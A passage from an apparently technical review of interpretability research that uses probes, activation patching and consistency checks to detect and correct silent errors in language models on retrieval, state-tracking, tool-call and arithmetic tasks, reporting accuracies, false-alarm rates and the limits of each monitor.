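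Only the gate margin can detect failures while the model is running, and the failures it detects are visible without it. The value margin detects silent failures, but computing it requires V, so it is useful for diagnosing errors in tests where researchers know the answer.

### What the probe recovers

Karim and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's final layer to read the correct value, then tested it on held-out cases where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. In the task with two keys and 256 filler tokens, the probe was right 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing among 50 candidates. Probing the middle layer gave only 8% accuracy.

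The 2% baseline is too low because only two of the 50 values are assigned to a key in that prompt. A probe that detected those two and guessed between them would be right half the time. The last column of the table gives this stricter baseline.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's best candidate correct | Probe correct when the model chose wrongly | Guessing among assigned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
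| Two keys | 256 | 26% | 74% | 50% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 7% | 35% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 12% | 33% |

Only the first row is clearly above the stricter baseline. The other rows show that some information about the value survives, but they don't show that the model has connected it with the right key.

A readable value may also be the model's second-ranked token. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined six models that mispredicted a variable in a Python program. The value that a probe recovered was the second-ranked token in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe never did better than the model's own scores. In such cases, the output already contains much of what the probe finds, and the correct value ranks just below the token the model predicted.

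Activation patching gives some idea of where misleading filler interferes with the correct value. Karim and colleagues copied activations from prompts with harmless filler into prompts with misleading filler. In three models, activations from several late attention layers moved the scores back towards the correct value, while those from the last MLP blocks tended to move them away, much as in Venkatesh's counting experiments. No single layer restored more than 36% of the difference.

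Restating the value had a far larger effect. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 two-key questions correctly. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, so that a copy was always near the question, it answered 399 correctly. This shows that the model can do the task over a short distance, but not that it still held the value over the long one, because each repetition supplies the value again. The researchers designed controls that repeat an irrelevant statement or the wrong value, but they report results only for repeating the correct value.

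### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues express the idea of a value that is "present but not used" in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If H is the model's internal state at the point of answering and Y is the candidate it ranks highest, then

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

The model computes the answer Y from the state H, so used information cannot exceed available information. The ratio of used to available information is 1 if the answer contains all the information about V that is in the state, and close to 0 if it contains almost none of it.

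Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a minimum amount of information. For M equally likely values and an error rate ε,

I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the third is what remains unknown when it is wrong. With 50 candidates and an accuracy of 74%, ε is 0.26 and the bound is

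3.91 − 0.57 − 1.01 ≈ 2.3 nats

Such a readout would supply at least 2.3 of the 3.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) needed to identify the value with certainty. The model itself chose the right candidate 25.5% of the time, for which the same formula gives only 0.45 nats.

Subtracting 0.45 from 2.3 nats does not show that the model wastes nearly 2 nats. The probe's 74% comes only from cases where the model was wrong, and the values may not be equally likely among those, so Karim and colleagues call the 2.3 nats a proxy and not a bound. The 0.45 nats is a minimum, so the model may use more information than that. For example, a model that always named the next value on a fixed list would be wrong every time, yet its answers would carry all 3.9 nats. These figures are also averages over many prompts, while a monitor has to judge one answer at a time.

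### Alarms that do not need the right answer

Karim and colleagues test a method that can flag individual answers, using the model's text rather than its activations. The model writes out its reasoning and cites a passage from the prompt for each claim. A second model judges each claim twice, once with the cited passage and once without it. If the passage adds too little support, the method flags the answer.

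With 2,048 filler tokens, 99.5% of Mistral-7B's answers that passed the audit were correct, so the audit caught nearly all the errors. But 63.7% of the answers it flagged were also correct. With 1,024 tokens, it flagged 45% of the answers, and 97% of those were correct.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests a disagreement signal from activations on a similar task. Each prompt contains eight names paired with eight actions, 64 random tokens and a question about which action belongs to one of the names. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, its probe identified the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probe's output matched the new name's action about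 half the time on average, ranging from 11% to 98% across the models. A probe that detected only which actions were present would have matched it 12.5% of the time.

Their alarm's score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe and the model disagree. A probe that is 90% confident gives a score of +0.9 if they agree and −0.9 if they disagree, and low scores predict errors. The table shows how much this score improved AUROC over signals from the output, averaged over the 16 models.

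| Compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's top two candidates | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy over the possible actions | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The probe may offer no gain over entropy, which takes almost no computation. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the gap between the top two candidates, so any benefit comes from comparing the probe's value with the model's answer.

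The internal sign of failure seems to carry over to new conditions. In six models, probes still detected failures better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the names and actions, the distracting prose or the amount of interference changed. Their average gain over confidence was 0.100.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe to correct the model's answers. In a version with six pairs and 256 distracting tokens, they pushed the activations towards the probe's value whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, and random pushes of the same size repaired fewer errors. This is better evidence than the probe alone that the direction matters to the output. However, the correction also turned between 3% and 36% of the right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. It worked less well in a second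 implementation that used one fixed site for every model, repairing 25% to 59% of the errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. In those small models, even pushing towards the known correct value repaired no more than 38% of the errors, so a better probe would not have solved the problem.

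## Tracking objects through moves and swaps

Reading back a stored value is harder when the value has changed. Suppose Box A contains an apple, Box B a book and Box C a cup. Someone swaps the contents of A and B, then those of B and C. The apple goes to Box B and then to Box C. In the opposite order, the same two swaps would leave the apple in Box B. No sentence links the apple to Box C, so a model can't copy the answer. It has to apply the second swap to the result of the first.

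This is state tracking, which *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines as computing a final state from an initial state and a sequence of actions:

final state = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₁)(x)

Here x is the initial state, δ₁ is the first action, and ∘ means that each action applies to the result of the earlier ones.

### How many updates fit in one pass

In a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain that this makes state tracking difficult because each new state depends on the old one, so the model has to compute it in a deeper layer. If every swap takes one layer, a model with 32 layers can track at most 32 swaps. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model can write down the current state and read it back at the bottom layer.

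A model can also save layers by combining swaps before applying them. The two swaps above combine into one rearrangement that moves the contents of A to C, B to A and C to B. One layer can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next can merge pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a model can solve any problem with a finite set of states if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. They calculate that 32 layers can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 440,000. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers can track rearrangements of five or more objects for every input length.

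Real models fail long before these limits. A transformer in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) learned to combine at most six rearrangements of five objects and performed at chance on twelve or more, even with eight times the usual training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests this is partly because transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length.

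General-purpose models can fail even sooner. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B to give the result of two consecutive rearrangements without visible reasoning. The model was right in 3 of 100 cases and typically repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. Depth can't explain such early failures, so we need to look at the methods models have learned.

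### Trees and parity in specially trained models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after every step. Each model learned one of two methods, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which.

In models that merge rearrangements in a tree, the maximum sequence length at which a probe could read the correct arrangement grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Activation patching showed a matching pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time.

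Other models start with a shortcut based on parity. Any rearrangement can be made with a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. A model can find the parity of a whole sequence in a few layers by counting the odd rearrangements, and some early attention heads in these models attend to exactly those. With five objects, parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements. The model then uses a tree-like process to choose among the rest.

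A monitor could compare the parity that a probe reads from the early layers with the parity of the model's answer, but this would be a poor test of whether the answer is correct. On sequences longer than those in training, these models start giving wrong arrangements before they start getting the parity wrong. At lengths between those two points, nearly all the wrong answers would pass the check, because the parity shortcut shapes wrong answers as well as correct ones.

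### Models that collect the facts when asked

Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state at every step. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models without such training. Each story describes the contents of seven boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved. It ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

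If CodeLlama-13B tracked all the boxes while processing the story, its activations at the final "the" might show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box it was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the story, accuracy stayed below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

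A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, so Tang and colleagues also probed other positions, including the full stop after the last operation, with no better results. They then tested whether the model works through the operations in order at the last token. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they found no such order. The model apparently collects the relevant facts from the whole story at once, after it reaches the question.

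Because the model keeps no running record of the boxes, there is no mid-story error for a monitor to detect. The error arises at the end, when the model combines the information it has collected.

A monitor could still compare the model's answer with the probes' predictions for the box in question. But the probes are wrong for about one mentioned object in ten, so for a story with ten objects, we would expect about one mismatch even when the model answers correctly. Whether the comparison would catch errors depends on how accurate the probes are when the model is wrong, which Tang and colleagues do not report.

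### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Knowing how a model combines facts makes some of its errors predictable. When CodeLlama-13B processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", its activations mark the jar as removed. A probe can detect this "remove tag" at both the word "jar" and the box number. Erasing the tag at "jar" made the model list the jar again, while erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore relies on a tag that records that the jar is gone but not which box it left, and it apparently doesn't use the box information that the probe can detect.

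This flaw doesn't show up in the standard test stories because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three situations in which the tag should cause errors. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected this error.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B, object left out | CodeLlama-13B, corrected | Llama-3.1-70B, object left out | Llama-3.1-70B, corrected |
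|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the story removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the story removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The story removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The prediction holds for CodeLlama in all three situations and for Llama in two. The 50% in the last row means little, because Llama made only a handful of errors there. Erasing the tag works less well when an object returns, probably because the model also has to put the removal and the return in the right order.

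The repair can't be active all the time, since erasing the tag also brings back objects that really are gone. A program that reads the text might be enough to identify the stories that need it. For CodeLlama, a rule that flags every removal from the wrong box would be right at least 84% of the time. The rule has to fit the model, because flagging every returning object would be useful for CodeLlama but almost always wrong for Llama-3.1-70B.

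### Swaps applied at retrieval

Models can also postpone applying a swap until they need its result. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used stories with three boxes, one object in each and a single swap. Earlier research had found that models link a box and its object through a shared marker in their activations, called a binding ID. The model leaves these links unchanged after a swap and uses the swap to redirect its search when it is asked a question. If Boxes R and S have traded contents and the question is about R, the model looks up the object originally listed with S.

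In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads are enough to track objects correctly in most cases. With the outputs of all the other heads replaced by averages, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the intact model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

One group of these heads selects where to look for the answer and passes on that location rather than the object itself. Oh and Demberg took the heads' attention pattern from a story with the answer in a different position and copied it into the original story. This strongly raised the score of the object at that position in the original story. When the two stories differed only in their objects, copying the pattern had almost no effect on the score of the other story's object.

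A monitor could check whether these heads point to the right object, but it would first have to work out the right location from the text. It might also look for attention split between two objects, which doesn't require knowing the answer. Gemma 2 9B made no errors on these stories, so Llama 3.2 3B, which was right only 71% of the time, would be a better model for studying failures. The heads don't work identically in the two model families, so a detector built for one might not work for the other.

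### Losing the state but not the last swap

Errors become common after several swaps in a row. Dai and Fan tested how well Gemma 4 26B tracks objects that change places when it doesn't write out its reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers with four objects. In the last column, the prompt gave the final state, so the model only had to read it.

| Swaps | Location of a moved object | Location of an object that never moved | What the last swap was | Location when the prompt gives the final state |
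|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 52% | 17% | 100% | 88% |

The model can still read the swaps and use a state that the prompt supplies, but it can't combine the swaps correctly. It even misplaces objects that were never swapped. Asking about an object that never moved could therefore be a simple check, since a program can easily find the right answer. But this check would raise many false alarms, because with three objects and two swaps, the model located moved objects 90% of the time but unmoved ones only 35% of the time.

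The same pattern appears in other models. Dai and Fan tested 33 models with four objects and measured how many swaps each could handle while still being right more than half the time. Beyond that limit, accuracy was 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. At or beyond the limit, the models still identified the last swap 89% of the time, though they had only two options to choose from. A monitor that checks whether a model has understood the latest event would therefore miss most of these failures.

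Without reasoning, the number of swaps a model could follow was typically about a tenth of the number of items it could count. GPT-5.4 could count 208 items but follow only four swaps. Llama 3.3 70B could follow three swaps, despite having 80 layers.

### A partial state that reasoning can rebuild

Dai and Fan also applied their transplant method to these histories, and the results complicate the idea that models keep no running state. They took histories of two swaps in Gemma 4 26B and replaced the activations of the second swap's line with those from a history with a different first swap. The line's text was identical in both histories. If its activations contained information about only the second swap, the replacement should have made no difference.

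When the researchers replaced the second line's activations, 42% of answers about the affected objects matched the other history across the six versions of the experiment, compared with 22% when they wrote the model's own activations back in. Replacing the activations of the entire history raised the share to 77%. The model still identified the real first swap every time. The second line's activations therefore carry some of the combined effect of both swaps, but not the whole state.

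This doesn't necessarily contradict Tang and colleagues, who studied other models and used operations that name the objects. They suspect that naming the objects makes a running state less necessary. Dai and Fan's swaps name only the locations, so the model can't find an object's last move by searching for its name.

When Dai and Fan turned on written reasoning, the transplant stopped working. The model reapplied both swaps from the text and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 complete replies. The only sign of the altered activations was that the reasoning grew longer, from 135 to 203 tokens with three objects and from 165 to 210 with four. Unusually long reasoning could be a sign that a model is repairing a bad internal state, but these disruptions were artificial and nearly all the answers were right.

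Reasoning also helps models follow longer histories. It raised the limit in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. That factor is uncertain because most of the models ran out of tokens or showed no clear limit. Reasoning hardly helped models count identical items.

How far reasoning extends the limit depends on the model and the task. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a series of moves to a target arrangement. Accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 moves, and they attribute this to a limit of the architecture. Lee's results with newer models make a general limit of that size unlikely. Using reasoning alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people. Lee's task is easier in one respect, because the models were given the moves and only had to follow them.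 Even so, five of the ten models Lee tested solved at most one list.

### Finding the first error in a chain of tool calls

When a model writes down its state, we can see exactly where an error occurs. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a code of 32 characters. The calculation has 64 rounds, and its state is four numbers. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next. A complete run takes 196 calls.

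With the provider that worked best, 34 runs produced a code. Of those codes, 21 were correct and the other 13 were silent failures. Another 71 runs never produced a code, although some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped.

If errors were independent, 21 correct codes in 34 runs would correspond to a success rate of about 99.8% per call:

0.998¹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.68 and 0.997¹⁹⁶ ≈ 0.55

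Even very rare errors therefore ruin many runs. But the errors were not entirely random. The most common new error was in the step that moves the four numbers to new places after each round, which is itself a small rearrangement. The tools then computed correctly with the wrong inputs, so every later state was wrong.

Another recurring error was a jump from round 39 to round 48. It occurred in seven long runs, none of them successful. The skipped rounds are the second half of a block of 16, and a couple of runs also skipped the second half of the previous block. Pai and Xian suggest that this error may be characteristic of the model. They did not examine activations, so the cause is unknown, but a monitor could check these rounds more closely.

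The model needed its earlier reasoning as well as the written state, but some providers remove that reasoning between calls. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into the model's visible replies did not help.

Pai and Xian found the first error by comparing each call with a correct run. A monitor wouldn't need the correct run, because the numbers the model passes to a tool should match the results of earlier calls. A short program could check that they match and that no round is missing. But that program would contain almost everything needed to run the whole procedure, so the check makes more sense for work in which only part of the procedure follows fixed rules.

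### Monitoring each update

Lee's system tracks the state outside the model. A small trained component reads each rearrangement from the activations of an intermediate layer, and ordinary software combines the results. The monitor therefore only has to check whether the component read each rearrangement correctly. It marks a reading as uncertain when the gap between the scores of the two most likely readings is small.

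Lee tested this rule on recorded runs that contained 24 misreadings. All 24 had gaps below the alarm threshold, so the system never presented a wrong state as certain. Without the rule, those errors would have made the state wrong at 89,964 later positions. But once the system had marked one reading as uncertain, every later state was uncertain too, unless new information resolved the uncertainty. In long texts, this left between 74% and 99.7% of positions uncertain.

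The rule can also miss errors. A 25th misreading, which Lee found later, had a gap of 261, well above the threshold of 188. It would have caused false certainty if earlier readings had not already made the state uncertain. In another test, the component misread event 278 of 43,687, and that one error left the state wrong from there to the end.

For text in a fixed format, a simple pattern-matching program identified the room swaps as well as reading activations did. Reading activations would be more useful for ordinary language, but the readings are much less reliable there. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a separately trained component identified the recorded change 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for guesses based on how common each value was.

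## Addition: comparing the model's answer with the one its activations contain

Addition also has a state that changes from step to step, the carry, but small models almost always get short sums right. Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of those answers had the wrong hundreds digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, so the hundreds digit comes first. A monitor can look for nearly all of these errors at a single position, the equals sign, just before the model writes that digit.

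### Reading a digit as an angle

In deep layers, the activations at the equals sign form a cluster for each hundreds digit, and the clusters lie roughly on a circle. Sun and colleagues designed a probe for this shape. It has two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, which project the residual stream x onto a plane, and it reads the digit from the angle of the resulting point:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

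The function atan2 returns the angle of the point with those two coordinates, so each digit takes up 36 degrees.

Suppose the sum is 358 + 347 = 705, and the model omits the carry and is about to print 6 as the hundreds digit. A circular probe trained on the digits that the model prints might give an angle of 214°, which corresponds to 5.9 and rounds to 6. A second probe, trained on the correct digits, has different weights, so it might give 254° for the same activations, which corresponds to 7.1 and rounds to 7. The detector flags an error because the two digits differ.

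A plain linear probe failed in every layer. In the last layers, the circular probe predicted the digit the model printed with about 92% accuracy. It did as well as a small neural network and logistic regression, which has a separate weighted sum for each digit. The same three types of probe also predicted the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy on a set of sums with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the model.

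### Turning two readings into an alarm

Sun and colleagues tried five detectors on this set of 800 sums, using 560 for training and 240 for testing. Three detectors compare the digits from two separately trained probes, and differ in whether the probes are circular, logistic or small neural networks. The fourth trains two circular probes together to predict whether the answer is right from the difference between their angles. The fifth is a single neural network trained directly on answers labelled right or wrong. In the late layers, most detectors were more than 90% accurate and some came close to 95%.

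Only the first three detectors clearly produce disagreement signals. The fourth detector's angles don't have to represent the printed and correct digits, because its training never scores the two angles separately. The fifth, like El-Shangiti and colleagues' directly trained detector, can succeed even if the activations don't contain the correct digit.

The balanced set also makes the detector look more practical than it is. In ordinary use, 10,000 sums would include about 104 errors. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would catch about 99 of those errors but also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong. Sun and colleagues compare their detectors with guessing, but not with the probability that the model gives to its own digit. If the model splits its probability between two digits, such as 6 and 7, the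 low probability of the digit it chooses might reveal many of the same errors.

### Is the probe adding the numbers?

Sun and colleagues' evidence that the probes were not doing the addition themselves comes from layer 5, where, as the first section described, probes could read both numbers but not yet their sum. If errors on the six digits are independent, the accuracies at that layer imply that all six can be read correctly together about 78% of the time. A probe that had learned to add should therefore have found the sum's hundreds digit at least that often.

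This shows that the probe did not learn to add from the format of layer 5. But it could still be completing a sum that the model has only partly computed. By the late layers, the model may represent the sum of the two hundreds digits and, separately, a rough estimate of whether there is a carry. A probe that combines the two would give the right digit even if the model never combined them correctly.

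An alarm can work wherever the last step happens, as long as the probe's digit is more reliable than the model's. But the claim that the model had the right answer and failed to print it depends on where that step happens. Sun and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results can't settle that claim.

### From bare sums to written steps

The detectors also work on sums inside longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues took word problems that need only addition from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, gave them new three-digit numbers, and prompted the model to write every step as an equation. In one problem, the model had to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour, and it answered 2,745 instead of 2,645. On 685 such equations, detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate, roughly as good as detectors trained on the equations themselves.

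The detectors' accuracy seems to depend on the fixed format. When the model reasoned in its own words, the best detector trained on bare sums was only 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct digit became harder to read than the printed one, with best accuracies of 69% and 87% respectively. More varied training data might help. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that number probes trained on artificial arithmetic in Llama 3.2 1B did poorly on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. Probes also do much worse on activations averaged over a whole arithmetic step, as the next section describes.

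Sun and colleagues then used the single neural network as a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. They describe the 685 steps as roughly balanced between right and wrong, which would mean the detector missed nearly half of the errors. After each flagged step, they added "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and the equation up to the equals sign. The model corrected 11.8% of the flagged errors, or 21 steps, and left all 22 right answers unchanged. When the prompt used "That's definitely wrong" instead, the model corrected 9% and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

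### Longer sums in newer models

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test than one limited to the hundreds digits of short sums. It covers every digit of the answer when Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and Qwen3-8B adds three twelve-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete sums.

They explain most errors as misjudged carries. A model that writes from the left has to work out each carry before it writes the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential, Φ, which adds up the columns to the right:

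Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 358 + 347, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 15, so Φ is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 and the carry is 1. If the model estimates Φ with random noise of standard deviation σ, and f is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

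P(error) = Q(f/σ) + Q((1 − f)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance of missing a carry and the second the chance of adding one too many. With σ = 0.05, the value that best fits Qwen3-4B's errors, the model would miss the carry in our example about 16% of the time. At Φ = 1.5 it would almost never fail.

The actual errors follow this pattern fairly well. They cluster near whole numbers, and the curve explains 80% of the variation in the error rate. In one analysis, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. The estimated noise rises to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five.

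For the fifth digit of Qwen3-4B's answers, a linear probe on the final layer predicted the digit the model printed with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%. A second probe, which predicted whether the printed digit was right, reached 82.4%. Wen and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp internal error signal, only a gradual change as a sum approaches the boundary between two digits. The second probe may therefore be detecting difficult carries, which a program could find from the prompt alone.

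The 94.9% figure is weak evidence that the activations still contain the correct digit when the model makes a mistake, because a probe that read the printed digit would also be right whenever the model was. A more informative test replaced the model's digit with the correct-digit probe's whenever the two differed. In Qwen3-4B, this corrected 32% of the wrong digits and made 2.3% of the right ones wrong. An alarm that compares the same probe with the printed digit would therefore catch at least 32% of the errors. That is far less than Sun and colleagues' results suggest, though these sums are harder and this probe was apparently trained on the natural mix of mostly right answers.

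Wen and colleagues also built a disagreement signal that works without reading the correct digit directly. One probe reads the last digit of the current column's sum, and another estimates Φ. The system replaces the printed digit if it doesn't equal the column sum plus a plausible carry. The table compares the share of correct digits under each method. Its last column uses Sun and colleagues' method of asking the model to redo the step.

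| Model | No correction | Correct-digit probe overrules | Column sum and carry check | Model redoes the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 89.1% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% | 95.5% | 94.6% | 88.1% |

All three models did worse when asked to redo the digit, so Sun and colleagues' modest success does not extend to this setting.

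The check on column sums can miss errors where it is most needed, because it accepts any carry consistent with a Φ within 0.1 of the estimate. If the estimate is 1.05, for example, it accepts carries of both 0 and 1, and therefore both 6 and 7 as the digit. Without this tolerance, the check corrected more of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits (44% instead of 30%), but it changed so many correct digits to wrong ones that the share of fully correct sums fell from 28% to 23%.

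### When the sum is missing

In much larger models, the correct sum may not be readable from the activations when the answer is wrong. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without written reasoning, but a row of dots or other filler gave them extra positions at which to compute. The logit lens showed the two recalled numbers, here 74 and 6, at the filler positions. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model was right, but was absent when it was wrong, even though the two numbers were still readable.

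Part of this result is unavoidable. When the model is wrong, the lens can't show the correct sum at the last layer, because there it shows the model's own answer. The lens may also have missed the sum, since in Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues' probes could read the correct digit about six layers before the lens could. Still, a disagreement detector could not get the correct sum from these readings. A monitor could read the two recalled numbers, add them itself and compare the result with the model's answer. This would catch mistakes in the addition but not a wrongly recalled atomic number.

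### How models check a written sum

A model can also check a sum after writing it, without any probe. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models do this. Each prompt contains a word problem and a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model must judge whether the reasoning is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the conclusion or in both. The table shows how often a model both rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version.

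| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models detect that 16 and 13 don't match, but they mostly fail to flag the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". All four can compute 5 + 8 correctly when asked, so they evidently don't use that ability to check the solution.

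Bertolazzi and colleagues trace this to attention heads they call consistency heads, which attend strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the corresponding digit in the equation when the two match. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, six of these heads are in layers 12 and 13.

To test their role, the researchers gave the model solutions with the same wrong number in both places. They replaced the six heads' attention patterns with patterns from a solution whose numbers didn't match, and made them about three times as strong. The model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions. As a control, the researchers patched six randomly chosen heads. Patching consistency heads also worked in the other three models. The heads therefore influence the verdict, but the intervention adds a false signal of a mismatch rather than helping the model detect that 5 + 8 is not 16.

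The researchers had first located the relevant components using only prompts that the models judged correctly, which is a reason for caution. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of components that researchers had identified as responsible for a language task in GPT-2 small. When the activations of all other components were replaced with their averages, these sets reproduced at least 97% of the model's right answers but only 11% to 42% of its errors. The patching test is stronger evidence for the consistency heads because it used prompts on which the models fail.

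*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined 500 solutions from each of three small models. When the final answer was wrong, it still matched the last number in the model's own reasoning in 90% to 96% of cases. A check for matching numbers would pass nearly all of these, so if models check their work this way, they will miss most of their own errors. For the same reason, a monitor that watches the consistency heads could find copying errors between a calculation and its conclusion, but not errors in the calculation.

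A separate group found a similar check in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to combine given numbers into a target (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*). After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Disabling as few as three attention heads that attend to the target stopped it from recognising correct solutions. The researchers found similar components in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In this task, the target gives the model an independent number to compare its result with, but a miscalculation that happened to produce the target would presumably still pass.

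### Computing late, checking early

The models may fail to use their own arithmetic because they compute the result too late. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, the components that compute the sum are mostly in high layers, while those that check the solution are mostly in middle layers. A linear probe could read the correct result only in the higher of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's 28 layers. By then, the consistency heads have already compared the written numbers.

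Differences between the models only partly fit this explanation. The correct result is partly readable in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which did best on consistent errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which did worst.

The researchers then copied the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of "16" and added it to layer 1 at the next position, where the written 6 is. At the first digit, the model is predicting what the second should be, so its late layers should contain the correct 3. With this change, Qwen-2.5-1.5B became far better at rejecting consistent errors, with a gain of around 81%, presumably in percentage points. Its performance on errors in the equation alone fell little or not at all. Two of the other models also improved a great deal, and Llama-3.2-3B improved modestly.

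In effect, the model evaluates a disagreement signal itself, using its own late result instead of a probe's. But the researchers had inserted the errors into sums that the models could do. When a model makes its own mistake, the late layers lead it to print the wrong digit, so adding them back in might only confirm the error. Repeating the experiment on the sums that the model got wrong in Sun and colleagues' study would show whether it can use the correct digit that their probes recover.

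## Reasoning steps judged by the structure of their computation

Comparing a probe's output with the number a model prints cannot expose every reasoning error. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), it correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then wrote "7 * 14 = 98". The multiplication is right, so the output of a probe for the correct product would match the printed number. The model's mistake was multiplying before it added the other 7.

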